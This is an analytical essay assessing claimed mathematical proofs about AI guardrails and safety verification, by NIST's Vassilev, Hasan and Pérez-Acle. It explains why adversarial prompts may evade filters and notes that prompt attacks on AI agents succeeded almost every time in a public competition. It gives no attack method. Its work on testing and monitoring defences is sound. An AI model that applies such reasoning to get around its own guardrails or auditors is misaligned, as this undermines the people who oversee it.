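On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof about guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems instead of securing them once. NIST develops technical standards but does not regulate AI companies.

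*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), by a NIST scientist, proves that no checker can confirm every true statement about the prompts a policy forbids. A checker here confirms a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The result assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing is unlimited. A policy then forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting harmless text in front of it.

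The argument adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and uses the statement "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits". Let n be one million. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirmed such a statement, and print that prompt. This program might need 10,000 bits of fixed instructions, plus about 20 bits to write down the number one million. It would then be a 10,020-bit program that prints a prompt supposedly needing more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any prompt.

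The theorem therefore rules out a checker that can confirm every truth about forbidden prompts. But the truth that the checker cannot confirm concerns the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt correctly without knowing the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow. For example, a filter that accepts only 100 approved questions is a finite set of rules and blocks every other prompt, though it would make a poor chatbot. The theorem does not address whether a filter can be robust and still allow open conversation, which is what developers want to know.

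A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one of the two cases its proof considers, the statement about program length is false. The checker should not confirm a false statement, so this case gives no example of a true statement that the checker fails to confirm. Vassilev also remarks that testing every prompt of permitted length would take more resources than exist on Earth. This is a fair point about practical limits, but neither proof uses it.

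NIST recommends that red teams keep searching for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails against each one they find, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible, but evidence from practice supports it better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The theorem is not a reason to update the guardrails, because if every finite set of rules were bound to fail, the updated set would fail too.

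The best argument for updating is that it could make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can pay, which is what NIST hopes to achieve. An auditor could test this by recording how many hours a red team needs to break the system after each update. If the hours do not rise, the updates are not making attacks more expensive.

### An argument that holds for any computing budget

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for a million random digits. Hasan considers records of single interactions, each containing an input, the system's output and the policy that applies. For any fixed sound verifier and large enough n, there is no proof that a particular record both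 complies with the policy and has complexity above n. The argument is again that a short program could otherwise search for such a proof and print the record.

More computing would not help, because the theorem limits which proofs exist, not how long it takes to find them. Hasan's further conclusion, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity, does not follow from the theorem. The theorem concerns the statement that a record is both compliant and complex, and the complexity half is enough to make that statement unprovable. Suppose a robot's policy is never to move faster than two metres per second. A record with a million random camera readings and a speed of one metre per second is very complex, yet a verifier only has to compare one with two to certify that it complies. It can certify every compliant record in the same way, however complex the camera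 readings are.

Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This can be useful because checking a proof usually takes much less computation than finding one, but the theorem is not about the amount of computation needed.

Both results would hold even if computing were free, so they have no bearing on what auditors can afford. They also don't prevent anyone from proving the properties of the aircraft networks. A company that had not verified a particular system would have to give a different reason.

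### Duties that a record can settle

Pérez-Acle's theorem about gatekeepers concerns the property of interest, whether a program ever performs a forbidden action. It comes with a construction that takes any sound set of rules and finds a safe program the rules cannot certify. Applied to four simple safety checkers, the construction produced such programs in fewer than 1,400 characters.

Pérez-Acle argues that a finite record can establish that a program did something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acted, but not that it will never do something. A rule-writer who needs a program never to do something can either approve only programs on a conservative list, which leaves out some safe ones, or enforce the rule while the program runs.

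Legal duties also differ in how easily they can be verified. Anyone can check whether a company published its framework, and a regulator can check whether an incident report arrived within 15 days, but no test results can establish that a system is "as resilient as possible". Legislators in California and New York mostly chose duties that can be checked, because they are easier to enforce, but a company can fulfil nearly all of them and still release a dangerous model.
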